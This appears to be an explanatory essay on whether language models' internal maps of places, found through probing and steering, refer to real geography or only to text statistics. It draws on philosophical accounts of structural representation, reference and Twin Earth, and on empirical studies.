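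The model must have used the surrounding words to separate the two Georgias, so the separation doesn't rule out that the map represents text statistics. The Wikipedia article embeddings that Barenholtz tested also separate them. Each article's embedding is trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. These embeddings matched Pythia-2.8B at predicting coordinates and Llama-2-7B at predicting the year of a historical figure's death. The serious alternative to a map of places is therefore a map of how people write about each place, which can be quite detailed.

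### When does a correspondence count?

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented the best-known version of the worry about text. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on desert islands. After learning which signals usually follow which, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signals to coconuts. Some philosophers reply that structural correspondence provides the connection, since internal states arranged like the world could be about it without direct contact.

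Williams argues that structural correspondence alone can't determine what a map refers to, because it is too easy to find. A match may be a coincidence, like the one between a frog's brain and distant asteroids, or a side effect of another match. If a network's activations mirror the statistics of colour words, and those statistics mirror the colours, then the activations will mirror the colours too, even if the network relies only on the statistics. The same holds for city names and the cities themselves.

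On this view, the deciding factor is whether the system exploits the correspondence. Williams takes the details mainly from Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defend a similar view in *Structural representations: causally relevant and different from detectors* (2017). A detector responds when something is present, as a smoke alarm does. A structural representation works more like a map, whose user does better the more closely the map resembles the terrain.

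Place cells are the standard example. In several models of route planning, a rat's place-cell network can run while the rat stays still and find the shortest route to a goal from the connections among the cells. If strong connections link cells for distant places instead of adjacent ones, the rat will run into walls. So the correspondence between connections and places helps explain why the rat reaches its goal.

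Williams divides exploitation into two requirements, causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relations in question. In an example from Shea, slight differences in colour among a person's neurons happen to match some relation among things around them. Almost certainly no brain process responds to the colour of neurons, so the colours don't represent that relation.

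For language models, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the activation for China produced "Beijing", and adding it for Somalia produced "Mogadishu". Adding the vector often raised the capital's rank without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams treats this as a hint that processing responds to some relations between activations, and says each relation, including distance, needs separate evidence.

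Unlike decoding, steering can provide evidence of causal sensitivity. But an edit that changes an answer may show only that the network responds to one activation, not to its relation to others. The experiments by Kang and colleagues gave better evidence that the relation matters, because moving one object affected the answers "near" and "far" differently depending on where the other object was.

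Success relevance means that the system does better at its tasks because its internal relations match the ones outside. Even if the frog's brain did respond to the distances that match the asteroids, a closer match wouldn't help the frog catch flies, so the frog isn't exploiting the match. For a model that only reads and writes text, this requirement seems to raise the octopus objection again, because all the model's tasks appear to be about text.

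### Warsaw or Kraków?

Williams replies that we can describe a language model's task in more than one way. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, the news spreads slowly, and nobody retrains the model. When someone asks for the capital, the model still outputs "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people are likely to write, because most people haven't heard about the change.

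Williams, again following Shea, decides which description applies by looking at how the system got its habits. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit lasted because those things were usually nutritious. Catching something small, black and inedible is therefore a failure for the frog. For a language model, the history that matters is its training.

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to better predict the next word of existing texts. It does not penalize a false continuation that matches the text. Many models then receive further training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns their preferences, and its ratings guide the model's training. An answer can be rated lower because it is false. Williams concludes that producing true answers can be part of such a model's task, whereas the overall task of a model with only pre-training is to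 predict likely words.

The contrast seems less sharp for geography, because the people giving feedback also know most places through text. If they haven't heard of Kraków, they will prefer "Warsaw", and their feedback will strengthen the answer the model learned in pre-training. Human feedback can correct common mistakes that a model learned from text only if someone notices them.

Pre-training also doesn't exclude a map of the real world, because an accurate representation of the world could be a step towards predicting text. Williams gives the example of predicting how somebody who knows little geography would complete a sentence about a country's capital. A model might start with the real capital and then change it to a likely mistake. But a model could also go directly from "Poland" to "Warsaw" using the statistics of the two words, so we can't tell which method it uses from its overall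 task alone.

### Setting places against text

Williams proposes an experiment to decide between the two methods. A researcher would adjust the activations in one layer to match the real relations more closely, then separately adjust them to match the text statistics more closely, and compare how much each change helps. This requires cases where the real relations and the text statistics differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja.

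If the model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, strengthening that relation should improve performance more than strengthening the statistical one in at least one layer. Performance means how well the model predicts text if it has only had pre-training, and how accurately it answers if it has also been trained with human feedback. Using the wrong measure could lead to the wrong conclusion about which relation the model relies on.

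Chen and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment that Williams discusses, moving GPT-Neo's activations towards and away from cities' real coordinates. Williams objects that GPT-Neo had only pre-training, so the researchers should have measured success by the probability of each answer in text, not by whether it named the right country. This probably makes little difference to their main result, since people usually name the right country too. The more serious objection is that they didn't test a competing arrangement based on text statistics. Moving an activation away from Tokyo's real position probably also moves it away from the usual descriptions of Tokyo, and either change could explain the wrong answers.

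Williams concludes that working only with text doesn't in principle prevent a model from exploiting a correspondence with the real world, but that the evidence that models do so is only suggestive so far. Researchers still need to find out which internal relations affect a model's processing, and to compare real-world relations with textual ones using a measure of success that fits the model's training.

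### Causal links to places

Other accounts put less weight on structure. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) focuses mainly on informational links between internal states and things in the world. A thermometer reading carries information about temperature because it varies with temperature. A language model might have an indirect link of this kind if its internal states vary with uses of the word "coconut" and those uses vary with the presence of coconuts.

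Williams points out that the second half of this chain is weak, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. Someone in Berlin can write about Lisbon, the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, or a Lisbon that exists only in a novel. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that a causal link inherited from human language may not be enough unless the model has also acquired, through learning or selection, functions that involve the world. Williams notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish pre-training from human feedback when they consider what task a model performs.

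Decoding is useful on this account because it measures information directly. An R² of 0.91 shows that Llama-2-70B's activations carry much information about where places are. They also carry information about how people write, and a probe trained on coordinates doesn't determine which kind of information it is the network's function to carry. Landmarks help identify which state varies with which city, and steering shows whether the network uses the information. To establish the information's function, researchers would also have to show why training preserved it.

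### Words with a history

Perhaps a model's words refer to places simply because ours do. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend this possibility in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, using the work of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. If ants left tracks in the sand that happened to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the tracks wouldn't be about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if a passer-by read them that way. But if a student called Luke sent the same sentence in a text message, he would be saying something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

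Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, yet his use of "Peano" refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man himself. Similarly, in Putnam's example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech, because speakers rely on experts to determine which tree each word applies to.

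A language model's training data has the same history. The octopus argument treats text as bare symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these symbols come from people who used them to refer to things. That history can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to the history itself. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model may belong to the linguistic community in the sense this requires, but they don't claim to have proved it.

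This answers a worry in *Language statistics as a window into mental representations*, which imagines alien scientists whose only evidence of humanity is a vast collection of documents. If they didn't already understand the language, statistics alone probably wouldn't tell them what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, because a word can refer to something even when its readers can't discover what that is.

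The membership requirement may still be hard to meet. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions, such as intending a word to apply to the same stuff as it does for other speakers. Whether language models have such intentions is controversial. Mandelkern and Linzen reply to one strong version of this objection, on which a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, with the counterexample of Luke, whose word "Peano" still refers to Peano even though his belief fits Gödel.

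On this account, the tests for mirror images have almost no bearing on whether a model's word "Lisbon" refers to Lisbon. A model could place Lisbon east of Berlin, or have no internal map, and its word could still refer to the city, just as Luke's word refers to Peano. Decoding, landmarks and steering would show how accurate the model's information is and whether the model uses it. The account is about words, so it doesn't follow that a direction in activation space refers to longitude.

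Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows why no test of the network alone could settle whether its map refers to places or to text about them. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both use the word "water" in the same way, but it refers to a different liquid on each planet because the word's history there involves a different liquid.

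Suppose the inhabitants of a mirrored planet had learned "left" and "right" from mirrored teachers and had written exactly the same books as we have (leaving aside the physics of radioactive decay). A language model trained there in the same way would have exactly the same weights as one trained here, so every probe of its activations would give the same result. Yet its word "left" would refer to what we call right, because of where its training data came from.

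### Are the labels doing the work?

On a deflationary view, an internal map isn't about anything until a researcher labels it. The activations have an arrangement and effects, and "longitude" is a convenient name for one direction among them. The researcher supplies the meaning, much like the passer-by who reads the ants' tracks as a sentence about Peano.

Barenholtz's comparison with other properties makes this view more attractive. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found that language models' activations distinguish sentences describing pain from sentences describing fear, sadness and other states. Barenholtz averaged the word embeddings of the same sentences, ignoring word order. These averages separated the pain sentences from the others with scores between 0.85 and 0.88, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Calling the resulting direction "pain" accurately describes what the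 sentences are about, but hardly anyone would say that an average of word embeddings represents somebody's pain.

A direction found with labels can also be described in more than one way. The sun takes an hour to cross 15 degrees of longitude, so a direction that increases with longitude also increases with mean solar time. A probe fitted to solar time would get exactly the same R² as one fitted to longitude. The deflationist holds that there is no further question about which of the two the network represents.

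But there is sometimes a reason to prefer one label over another. Madrid lies further west than London, yet its clocks are an hour ahead. If the network's supposed longitude direction placed Madrid east of London, "clock time" would describe it better. Williams's proposed experiment would make the same kind of comparison between real places and text about them.

Successful steering also shows that the network has structure that affects its behaviour, whatever label a researcher gives it. A deflationist can accept this and still deny that the structure is about longitude. That denial is harder to defend if the structure's match with real places explains why a system succeeds, because changing the researcher's labels wouldn't change whether a rat finds its food.

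### Places whose usual description misleads

Places that people often get wrong provide a simpler way to compare a map with text. Louwerse and Zwaan mention a 1978 experiment in which people misjudged whether Reno was west of San Diego. Reno is about 2.7 degrees further west, but it is in Nevada, which lies mostly east of California. People make a similar mistake about Windsor in Canada, which lies south of Detroit. If a probe trained on other cities placed Reno east of San Diego, this would suggest that the model relied heavily on the states' positions. A correct placement would be harder to interpret, because Reno's position is popular trivia and encyclopaedias give its coordinates.

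Louwerse and Zwaan ran a test of this sort on students' estimates of city populations. Las Vegas had 258,295 inhabitants in the official figures they used, and San Antonio had 935,933. Las Vegas appeared 209 times in the *New York Times* sample, and San Antonio appeared 127 times. On average, the students put the population of Las Vegas at about 1.5 million and that of San Antonio at 0.8 million. Some students may have been thinking of the whole Las Vegas area, which could explain part of this error. Across all 50 cities, the estimates correlated at 0.51 with the real populations but at 0.67 to 0.69 with how often the cities appeared in each newspaper.

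Although the students' estimates followed the text more closely than the facts, their mistakes were about the city of Las Vegas, not its name. Similarly, if a model's map reproduces the errors in its training text, this shows where the map came from but doesn't prove that it refers to the text.

The map from the *Los Angeles Times* had larger errors in the West than the maps from the two New York newspapers, and smaller ones in the Midwest. All three maps covered the same cities, so the differences must come from the text. A researcher could train otherwise identical language models on different regional newspapers and check whether their internal maps differ in similar ways.

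Gatti and colleagues showed 43 Italian students the names of pairs of Italian cities and asked them to choose the more northern city in each pair. The real difference in latitude predicted their accuracy better than the difference in linguistic latitude did, but linguistic latitude better predicted how quickly they gave correct answers. The students' judgements therefore seem to reflect both geography and text, and the same may be true of a language model.

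The London Underground offers a clearer contrast because its schematic map distorts the city's real layout. According to an earlier study, distances between linked stations on the map correlate at only 0.22 with the real distances. In *A map of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared word embeddings of station names with both layouts and reported that the embeddings align well with each. Text therefore contains traces of both the city and its well-known map, so decoding one layout doesn't show that the other is absent.

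### When the terrain decides

It is easier to separate places from descriptions with agents that move around, because a wrong map can make them fail. In the Sokoban experiments, for example, the network's success depended on pushing boxes onto real squares of the game's grid. Editing its representation of a route changed the route it took, which is good evidence of causal sensitivity. To test success relevance, researchers would also have to vary how closely the internal map matched the grid and measure how many puzzles the agent solved.

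Such a test could use a flight where the terrain and the text disagree. Suppose an agent has to fly from San Diego to Reno, which is about 750 kilometres further north and 230 kilometres further west, but it has read many texts that wrongly place Reno east of San Diego. A researcher edits the agent's activation for Reno to match the city's real position and runs the flight. The researcher then makes a matched edit to a position equally far north but 230 kilometres east of San Diego, and runs the flight again.

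The wrong position is the mirror image of the right one across the north–south line through San Diego, so the second edit is also a mirror-target control. If the agent reaches Reno after the first edit and misses it after the second, its success depends on a match with the terrain. The edits could have the opposite effect on a model that has to predict sentences from those texts, because the wrong position would help it. A researcher who measured only whether each edit moved the agent's answer west or east would get the same result in both cases.
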